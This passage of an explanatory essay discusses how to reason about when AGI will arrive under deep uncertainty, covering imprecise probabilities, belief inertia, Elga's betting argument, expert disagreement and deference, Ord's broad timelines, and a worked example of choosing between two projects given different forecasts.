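| Her range | 9–92 | 23–97 | 5–19 |

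Her range for 2036 is almost useless, but she avoids the problem with saying 50 per cent for every date. All three committee members think AGI is more likely by 2050 than by 2036, so she does too. She also has a fairly narrow range for AGI arriving between those dates. You can't work out that range from the ends of her ranges for 2036 and 2050, which is why defenders of imprecise credence keep the whole committee and not just its highest and lowest figures.

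A range also changes how she bets. Suppose her credence in AGI by 2036 runs from 10 to 80 per cent. She should buy the $1 ticket for less than 10 cents and sell it for more than 80, but at any price in between she may buy, sell or do neither. Someone with a single credence of 45 per cent switches from buying to selling at exactly 45 cents.

A single probability can be right even when evidence is thin. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, notes that we know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, yet 50 per cent is clearly right. He contrasts this with the case of a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. Nobody can say whether the chance that the next object is toothpaste is 18, 54 or 91 per cent. Predicting the date of AGI is more like predicting the next object from the bag,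 because the possible years have no symmetry like that between odd and even numbers.

### How a range narrows

Walley's *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (1996) contains a model in which a range starts as wide as possible and narrows as results come in. In one of his examples, someone has drawn from a bag of marbles six times and got red once. Imagine that each committee member acts as if she had seen two extra draws, but the members disagree about how many of those were red. The member who says neither was red gives the next draw a 1/8 chance of being red, and the one who says both were red gives it 3/8. The committee's range is therefore 12.5 to 37.5 per cent.

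Walley wanted the answer not to depend on how we list the possible colours. Laplace's rule does depend on this, because it gives red a chance of 2/8 with the list "red" and "not red", but 2/10 with a list of four colours. Walley's range is the same for both lists, so it avoids the partition problem that undermines the principle of indifference.

For AGI, each year is a draw and there have been no successes. After *n* failures the chance of success in the next year lies between 0 and 2/(*n* + 2):

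| Years without AGI | Chance in the next year (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100 |
| 1 | 0–67 |
| 8 | 0–20 |
| 70 | 0–2.8 |

The member with the highest figure can also give a chance for the next ten years. Her chance of another year without AGI is 70/72 in the first year, 71/73 in the second, and so on up to 79/81 in the tenth. When she multiplies these together, most of the terms cancel, leaving (70 × 71)/(80 × 81), or a 77 per cent chance of no AGI by 2036. The range for AGI by 2036 is therefore 0 to 23 per cent, and the same method gives 0 to 44 per cent by 2050. Laplace's answers of 12 and 25 per cent are near the middle of these ranges.

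The bottom of the range stays at 0 however many failures there are, since no number of failures can refute a member who thinks AGI is impossible. The top depends on how stubborn the committee members may be, which somebody has to choose because the evidence doesn't settle it. With one extra draw instead of two, the range for 2036 would be 0 to 12.5 per cent. Walley's model is still less arbitrary than a single starting probability.

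### Why a range from 0 to 1 can stay there for ever

Without any limit on stubbornness, the range may never narrow. Take evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 37, as in the previous section. Here is what it does to four committee members' credences in AGI by 2036:

| Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 10 | 80 |
| 80 | 99 |

A committee that ranged from 10 to 80 per cent now ranges from 80 to 99, so the person has learned a lot. But suppose the committee has a member for every probability from 0 to 1. After seeing the same evidence, all of them except those at 0 and 1 raise their figures, but the range is still 0 to 1. Each figure in between still has a member who holds it. The member now at 5 per cent, for example, started at 0.14 per cent, and stronger evidence would only put a different member there. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

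Walley's range for the next draw also starts at 0 to 1, but each of his committee members bases her opinion on at most two imaginary draws. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* considers a coin of unknown bias and a committee with no such limit. One member might behave as if she had already seen nine million heads and one million tails. After 500 real heads and 500 real tails, she still gives 90 per cent for the next head. Other members do the same for every other probability, so the committee's range is still 0 to 1. Walley's range would have narrowed to between 49.9 and 50.1 per cent after the same tosses.

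Joyce accepts inertia in this case. He argues that someone who knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change her mind. For people who find that hard to accept, he suggests removing members that rule out some biases or start too near 0 or 1. Vallinder proves that this doesn't work, because the range after any number of tosses still includes the whole original range.

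Vallinder's more general objection is to the reason for using ranges. Joyce wants a credence to go no further than the evidence. Before there is any evidence, this seems to require the full range for every claim that could be true or false, and the full range then never narrows unless the evidence settles the claim completely. The only way to avoid this is to exclude some probability functions from the start, and evidence can't be the reason for excluding them. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* starts from the same dilemma. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that inertia doesn't affect a large class of imprecise credences. Walley's model does avoid inertia, but the limit on stubbornness still has to be justified.

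So a person who says "anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent by 2036" can't also say she is waiting for more evidence. Her answer would change only if AGI arrived, 2036 ended without it, or someone proved that it must or can't arrive by then. If she thinks the AI results of 2026 should affect her answer, she already has a narrower range.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's case against ranges concerns what people do with them. Let H be the statement that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036. Someone offers our forecaster two bets, one straight after the other:

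- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

She knows in advance that both are coming, and nothing will change her opinion of H between them. If she takes both, she gains $5 whatever happens. The table shows what she can expect to gain on average at three credences:

| Credence in H | Bet A | Bet B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
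| 10% | +$12.50 | –$7.50 | +$5 |
| 45% | +$3.75 | +$1.25 | +$5 |
| 80% | –$5.00 | +$10.00 | +$5 |

Anyone with a single credence takes A if it is below 60 per cent and B if it is above 40 per cent, so she always takes at least one. If her credence is a range from 10 to 80 per cent, the committee disagrees about each bet. The natural conclusion is that each bet is optional, so she may refuse both and get nothing when she could have had $5 by taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that.

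Elga considers several rules that would stop her and rejects them all. She could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of the range, 45 per cent. But then her evidence would fix an exact price for every ticket, and she would lose her reason for objecting to exact probabilities. Refusing A could instead narrow her range to between 60 and 80 per cent, so that she accepts B, but then she would have changed her mind about AGI because she turned down a bet. She could also plan ahead, or judge the two choices as a pair. Elga replies that once she has refused A, B offers the same possible gains and losses as it would if nobody had offered A. If money is all she cares about, he sees no reason why B should be optional in one case and compulsory in the other.

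Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga conceded that his argument does not work against one rule. Under this rule, she picks the option with the best worst case and expects to do the same next time. If she takes A, she will then take B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. If she refuses A, she will refuse B too and gain nothing. She can foresee this when she is offered A, so she takes both bets.

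Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga hasn't established his conclusion. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think his assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and defend rules that permit but do not require her to refuse both bets. In a 2026 forum debate with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, one commenter treats the situation as a single choice between A, B, both and neither. Taking neither bet is worse than taking both whatever happens, so she can rule it out without having any view about H. This works if she sticks to her choice, but Elga would ask why she should do so after she has refused A.

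Elga shows that someone whose belief is a range of probabilities needs a rule for making decisions, and that the obvious rule lets her pass up free money. But it doesn't follow that her belief should have been a single number. People also face choices between goods they can't rank, such as two very different careers, and a series of such choices can go wrong in the same way, yet few would conclude that everyone must really have an exact ranking of careers.

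### When learning something makes the range wider

Another objection comes from a puzzle by Roger White, the philosopher who defended the principle of indifference. Our forecaster has no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin. It lands with the claim facing up.

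Before she looked, her credence in heads was exactly 50 per cent. Now she knows that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so her credence in heads has to match her credence in the claim. If her credence in the claim ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, her credence in heads now does too. If the denial had landed face up, her credence in heads would range from 20 to 90 per cent. Her range for heads gets wider whichever side she sees, an effect called *dilation*.

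White thinks it is irrational for her to have a precise credence now if she knows that she will have a wide range in a minute whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual reply, that each committee member is behaving properly. A member who gives the claim a 30 per cent chance will give heads 30 per cent if the claim lands face up and 70 per cent if the denial does, which averages 50. The members who raise their figures for heads in one case lower them in the other, so the committee ends up in a different state each time, even when the two ranges look alike.

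That reply seems right, but dilation can still cost her money. Suppose a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 45 cents and goes on sale only after the coin has landed. If she hasn't seen the coin, the ticket is worth 50 cents to her. Once she has seen it, the ticket's worst-case value is 10 or 20 cents, so under the worst-case rule she won't buy. She would pay up to five cents not to look. Elga notes in his errata that the rule that escapes his bets sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

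Dilation also means that the width of a range doesn't reliably show how little evidence someone has. Two equally trustworthy witnesses who contradict each other can produce a wide range, and so can having no witnesses. A forecaster who says "10 to 80 per cent by 2036" might mean either that there is little evidence or that there is strong evidence on both sides.

### Whether to give a best guess for AGI

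Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about how to make decisions when their distant effects are unclear, argued in 2025 that people should sometimes use a range of probabilities instead of a single best guess. He thinks we should narrow the range only as far as our evidence and general principles, such as a preference for simpler theories, justify. Forecasters' intuitions about AGI are only as reliable as whatever produced them, and forecasters have had almost no feedback on AGI itself. DiGiovanni concludes that the range should be wider the less an event resembles anything they have predicted before.

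The record of past forecasts gives him some support, because accuracy on short-range questions about AI hasn't yet shown whose AGI date to believe.

One objection is that the ends of a range are as arbitrary as a single number. DiGiovanni admits that they are vague, but thinks that a range from 45 to 65 per cent still commits a person to less than a single figure of 55 per cent does. Another objection is that she could average the committee. But the result depends on which quantities she averages. Suppose that between 10 and 40 units of work remain before AGI, and that researchers do between one and five units a year. The wait is between two and 40 years, with a midpoint of 21. If she takes the midpoints of the work and the pace instead, she gets 25 units at three a year, or a little over eight years. She needs a reason to prefer one method, just as she needed a reason to prefer one partition.

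A range leads to different behaviour from a credence of exactly 50 per cent. DiGiovanni's example is whether a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. Suppose two people learn that an open letter in favour of a pause has 40,000 signatures rather than 34,000. Someone whose credence was exactly 50 per cent should now lean slightly towards thinking that a pause would help, but someone whose credence was a range of 45 to 65 per cent might raise both ends a little and still not lean either way.

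Critics reply that if she has to choose, her best guess matters. DiGiovanni answers that she can choose for other reasons, such as her moral duties, and that what she would say under pressure need not be what she believes. He makes a good case that a person can be consistent without settling on one number. He leaves open how wide a range for AGI should be.

### The die with three hidden sides

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a kind of probability range to policymakers. He asks readers how likely a die is to land on a star if they have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

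One side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two sides definitely don't, which leaves 4/6 as the *Plausibility* of a star. The gap between the two is due to ignorance. To get a single probability, we have to assume something about the hidden sides. If they are like the visible ones, the probability is 1/3, and if each is as likely as not to have a star, it is 5/12.

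Lohn writes about AI catastrophe, but his method also applies to AGI dates. He divides an expert's opinion into certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A 25 per cent probability could then mean 25 per cent certainty for and 75 per cent against, with no ignorance. It could also mean 0.1 per cent for, 0.3 per cent against and 99.6 per cent ignorance, because the ratio of "for" to "against" is the same. The division would also separate the two meanings of "fifty-fifty". Someone with no idea would report almost complete ignorance, while someone who had weighed strong evidence on both sides would report very little.

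Combining experts' answers is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32 per cent, because each adds evidence in favour and neither offers any against. If the rest is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined Belief falls to 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule he uses. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results, and that analysts have had more practice at estimating probabilities. His two extra questions, about the strength of the evidence for the event and the strength of the evidence against it, are more useful than the arithmetic.

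### Whether to give numbers at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to using probabilities of AI catastrophe in policy. Lohn partly agrees, and adds that officials should be equally sceptical of experts' claims about how strong the evidence is. The objection is a good reason not to base a law on one person's estimate of 25 per cent. But it applies to low estimates too, so an official who dismisses 25 per cent as guesswork has no better grounds for acting as if the chance were zero.

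In 2024, Scott Alexander defended stating probabilities as numbers. He argued that people who aren't allowed to use numbers end up calling something a bit likely but not very likely, which is only a less clear way of giving a number. He also accepted that we can hold a probability lightly, which is close to saying that it has low resilience. His argument works well against replacing numbers with words, but not against ranges, because "10 to 80 per cent" is as clear as "45 per cent".

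Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, criticised the phrase "I don't know" in a 2006 post with that title. He objected to people refusing to give any probabilities, and readers who defended the post said that the right way to express ignorance is to spread probability widely across the possible answers. Others accused him of inconsistency, because when an interviewer asked him when an intelligence explosion would happen, he said he had no logical way of knowing and was reluctant to make up a date. One defender recalled that Yudkowsky put about half of his planning effort into scenarios before 2040 and half into later ones, so he must have had a distribution in mind.

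A wide distribution expresses most of what people mean by "I don't know". But a person forecasting AGI still has to choose one, and the committee's three distributions above have medians of 2027, 2036 and 2077. If she has a reason to prefer one of them, she can give a single number and say how easily she would change it. Otherwise, the range is more informative to other people about what she knows.

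## What should someone who does not know do with other people's forecasts?

A person with no estimate of her own still has to make choices that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether to start a long project. She might decide that if nobody can know, she doesn't need to act. She could also use other people's estimates, but these differ by decades.

### From "nobody can know" to "carry on"

Tyler Cowen's *Marginal Revolution* post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) makes the best-known argument from uncertainty, though it is more about what AI will do than when it will arrive. Cowen writes that nobody had much idea what printing or fossil fuels would lead to when they were new, and he thinks nobody today can foresee AI's effects beyond the short term. He argues for "radical agnosticism", the view that "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", including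 human extinction. He adds that people who keep arguing about the future become more pessimistic, because it is easier to describe how everything gets destroyed than how a changed world would work.

He favours going ahead with AI. He anticipates the objection that you wouldn't board a plane if you had no idea whether it could land, and replies that staying on the ground isn't an option. He argues that a long period of technological calm and American dominance is ending anyway, so people face radical uncertainty with or without AI, and with AI they at least get its benefits. He also supports work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, and has funded some of it.

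Scott Alexander, who named the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, couldn't find a sound argument behind Cowen's reasoning. He suggests Cowen may have been relying on a low base rate, since none of about a hundred major inventions since agriculture has killed everyone. But Alexander also counts about a dozen times when a human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. The first comparison suggests a risk near zero and the second near 100 per cent, and being uncertain is no reason to prefer either. He also rejects treating a danger as zero until somebody proves it, as some doctors did with the new coronavirus before anyone had studied whether it spread between people.

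Cowen's best reply is that he compares two options and never argues "we have no idea, therefore it'll be fine". He argues that if the effects of slowing AI down are as unpredictable as those of going ahead, it is reasonable to decide by the benefits we can foresee. Daily Nous (2023) read him as asking for humility from people who make sweeping judgements about AI.

That argument isn't a fallacy, but it needs premises that a real agnostic couldn't supply. Cowen predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and that international cooperation won't happen. He also leaves out the options between stopping and rushing ahead. A passenger who has to fly eventually can still ask for an inspection first, and alignment work is something like that inspection. Pointing out that each specific scenario is unlikely doesn't help his argument either, because the probabilities add up. If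 there were a hundred equally likely futures and 20 ended in catastrophe, each future would have a 1 per cent chance, but the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent.

Two months later, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), he argued that people worried about AI risk need a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain. This version of the argument is easier to defend because it concerns how much evidence a policy with serious drawbacks needs.

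People make the same inference about dates when they say there is no hurry because nobody knows when AGI will come. In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't erupt because experts consider that outcome credible too. Waiting for certainty doesn't work either, since Ord expects the uncertainty to last until only the crudest responses are possible.

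The opposite error is to treat ignorance as grounds for alarm. If "nobody can rule out disaster" were enough to justify halting AI, it would also justify racing ahead, because nobody can rule out that a halt would lead to disaster. Someone who gives extinction from AI a 50 per cent chance because she has no idea should, by the same reasoning, give 50 per cent to AI preventing an extinction. (Alexander doesn't do this. He said he had thought a lot about his own 2023 figure of 33 per cent.) As Cowen remarked about pessimism, people tend to give some probability to every item on a list. Someone who lists thirty ways for AI to go wrong will therefore probably give them too much in total.

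### Experts who disagree

Most of us adopt the weather forecaster's probability of rain. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) adds that if you know something the forecaster doesn't, such as that you have secretly been seeding the clouds, you should believe what she would believe if she knew it too. For AGI, however, many forecasters give different answers, so someone who doesn't know has to decide how to weigh them.

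Philosophers have mostly studied a simpler case, in which two people with the same evidence and equally good judgement reach different conclusions. Elga thinks each should give the other's conclusion the same weight as her own. In his example, you and a friend are equally good at judging horse races. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is equally confident that Horse B did. If you remained 70 per cent sure that you were right, you would be treating the disagreement itself as some evidence that you are the better judge. After enough such disagreements, you could conclude that you were far better than her without ever checking a result.

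Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, uses a restaurant bill to reach a similar conclusion. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each person's share, but one gets $43 and the other $45. He thinks they should now consider the two answers about equally likely. In a harder case, two doctors agree on all the facts about a patient, but one favours the simpler diagnosis and the other the diagnosis that fits the data slightly better. Each is 65 per cent confident. Christensen thinks it would be wrong for one of them to prescribe an excruciating treatment while admitting that the other's opinion is just as reasonable.

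Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence*, objects that the equal-weight rule bases belief entirely on the spread of opinion and gives the original evidence no weight. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 per cent chance of AGI by some date. One forecaster reads it correctly and says 20, while another misreads it and says 80. If they split the difference, both will say 50, and the rule counts both as reasonable, even though the second has not corrected his mistake and the first has moved away from the right answer. On Kelly's view, what they should believe depends on all their evidence, including both the disagreement and the facts they started from. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* maintains that equal weight, or something close to it, must still be right.

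Kelly seems right that a forecaster who has read the evidence well loses something by splitting the difference, but one who has misread it feels just as sure. Someone who hasn't studied the evidence can't claim to be the one who read it correctly, so it is sensible for her to start by giving the forecasts close to equal weight. She can still use Kelly's point by looking at forecasters' reasons as well as counting their opinions. For example, learning that algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed in 2020 was a good reason to give Cotra's original date less weight.

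Elga deliberately leaves open how to judge whether an adviser is any good. That is the harder problem with AGI, because no forecaster has a record like that of Christensen's friends.

Another common worry about equal weight is that it would leave us with no opinions on anything controversial, but this is less serious when the opinions are probabilities. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at just over 50 per cent, and Erdil puts it at about 20. Somebody who trusts them equally and averages their figures gets about 35 per cent, which is an opinion she can act on.

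### How many separate opinions there are

In Elga's example, the two friends judge the race independently, but AGI forecasters read one another's work, appear on the same podcasts and revise their numbers after the same reports.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that people in the AI safety community were treating one another's dates as separate pieces of evidence when most of what they knew came from the same ten or so people. That would make them too confident. One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI would soon pass a certain threshold. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and the ones he traced had heard it from Demis Hassabis. The dozen people added almost nothing to Hassabis's opinion, though it proved correct about a year later.

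A follow-up survey, *Deference on AI timelines*, asked forum users whose views on timelines they relied on most. The 91 respondents most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The respondents were volunteers, and some of those who named themselves may have been repeating Cotra's arguments.

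If the errors of *n* forecasters all have a correlation *r* with one another, then by a standard formula their average is as informative as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent forecasters. If *r* is 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred to just under two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AGI forecasts, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

Forecasters who have read each other's work can still serve as a check on it. Erdil accepts part of Kokotajlo's calculation, which is some evidence that the part is sound if he would have noticed a mistake in it. Someone who doesn't know should therefore ask forecasters how they got their numbers, as Clarke recommends. Two forecasters who used different methods and data tell her more than twenty who all adjusted the same model.

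She should also consider who becomes a specialist. Another commenter on Clarke's post points out that 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all respondents to the philosophy survey. Their expertise may have persuaded them, but people who already believed in God were probably more likely to choose the subject. The same could be true of people who forecast AGI for a living.

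### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines*, published on 19 March 2026, Ord's answer to expert disagreement is to spread probability widely. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years. He argues that to make a narrow forecast, you have to think it very unlikely that your peers see things more clearly than you do, although they do about half the time.

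Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's forecast at the time to a smart policymaker, who replies that he evidently has "no idea when it will happen", since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord considers this a pretty good summary of both Kokotajlo's forecast and his own. It understates how much information they contain, but he thinks it is much better than a single number. This "no idea" is very different from answering 50 per cent for every date. Ord gives about a one in five chance of it happening in the next five years, which is precise enough to plan with. For example, a book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his figures it keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have if AI were not a concern.

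Ord wrote eight months before METR's report on Anthropic. Interpolating between his figures gives about a 44 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036. If evidence like METR's were three times as likely when it arrives by then as when it doesn't, that evidence would raise his chance to 70 per cent and bring his median forward to about 2033. But the last 10 per cent of his probability would probably still lie in the second half of the century or later, because the evidence would reduce the chance of every date after 2036 by the same proportion.

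The November evidence makes early dates more likely but does little to narrow the range. A forecast that gives the next two years almost no chance is now hard to defend. A forecast that rules out the 2040s is also hard to defend, because METR's estimate was uncertain and Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagreed after it came out.

### Whether to favour early dates

One reply to Ord is that most people should plan for early dates even if later ones are more likely, because their work would matter more if AGI arrived early. Fewer people would have had time to work on the problem, and the risks would be greater. Useful work would also be easier to plan, because the world would look more like today's. Ord accepts that work now is more neglected. He thinks governments and universities should hedge more against early arrival, but suspects that AI safety specialists have gone past hedging and are betting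 on it.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. A later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. The paper also estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world could therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

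Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but that funders usually have more leverage if AGI arrives somewhat later. For work on improving the future in other ways, it favours timelines of ten years or more. It presents these estimates as rough, and they depend on contestable judgements, such as how much worse the future would be if China had more influence over it. But the note shows that whether early dates matter more depends on the kind of work.

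### A choice between two projects

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a funder has enough money for one project. Project A takes two years and produces 1 unit of benefit. Project B takes eight years and produces 3 units. If AGI arrives before a project is finished, that project produces nothing.

Let *a* be the chance that AGI is more than two years away, and *b* the chance that it is more than eight. Project A is worth *a* on average and project B is worth 3*b*, so B is better if *b* is more than a third of *a*. The funder therefore has to estimate the chance that AGI, if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, won't arrive in the next six years either. If that chance is more than one in three, she should choose B.

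If she gives AGI a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2028, *a* is 0.9 and the choice flips when *b* is 0.3, or a 70 per cent chance of AGI by the end of 2034. If she gives it 50 per cent by the end of 2028, the choice flips at an 83 per cent chance by the end of 2034. Since *a* can't be more than 1, anyone who gives AGI less than a two-thirds chance by the end of 2034 should choose B, whatever chance she gives it by the end of 2028.

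The table applies this to several forecasts. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI a 25 per cent chance of being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2034. Kokotajlo's figures are the ones Ord used in March: 28 per cent for the current presidential term, 35 per cent for the next and 13 per cent for the one after. The last three rows show the three ways of spreading probability over a wait of one to a hundred years. The forecasters use different thresholds, and some of their figures are interpolated.

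| Forecast | AGI by end of 2028 (%) | AGI by end of 2034 (%) | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 9 | 35 | 0.91 | 1.95 |
| Alexander | 29 | 50 | 0.71 | 1.50 |
| Kokotajlo, March | 28 | 70 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Equal weight over years | 1 | 7 | 0.99 | 2.79 |
| Equal weight over the logarithm of the wait | 15 | 45 | 0.85 | 1.65 |
| Equal weight over hazard rates | 67 | 90 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

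Project B does better in every row except the last. A funder who can't choose between the last three rows, whose probabilities of AGI by the end of 2034 range from 7 to 90 per cent, still has good reason to choose B. If the last row is right, she loses only 0.02 units, and if either of the others is right, she gains at least 0.8.

Kokotajlo has since changed his forecast to a more than 50 per cent chance of AGI before 2029. Even at exactly 50 per cent, he should choose A only if he also gives AGI a more than 83 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2034.

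The argument about early dates can change the result. Suppose project A does *k* times as much good if AGI arrives between 2029 and 2034, because fewer people will have prepared for it. A is then worth *k*(*a* − *b*) + *b*, which equals the value of B when *k* is 2*b*/(*a* − *b*). A is better than B only if *k* is above 5 on Ord's figures, or above about 1.5 on Kokotajlo's March figures. If the funder thinks A would do twice as much good in those years, B is still the better choice on Ord's forecast, but A is better on Kokotajlo's. She then needs to know whether the chance of AGI by the end of 2034 is closer to 35 per cent or 70, but not the exact figure.
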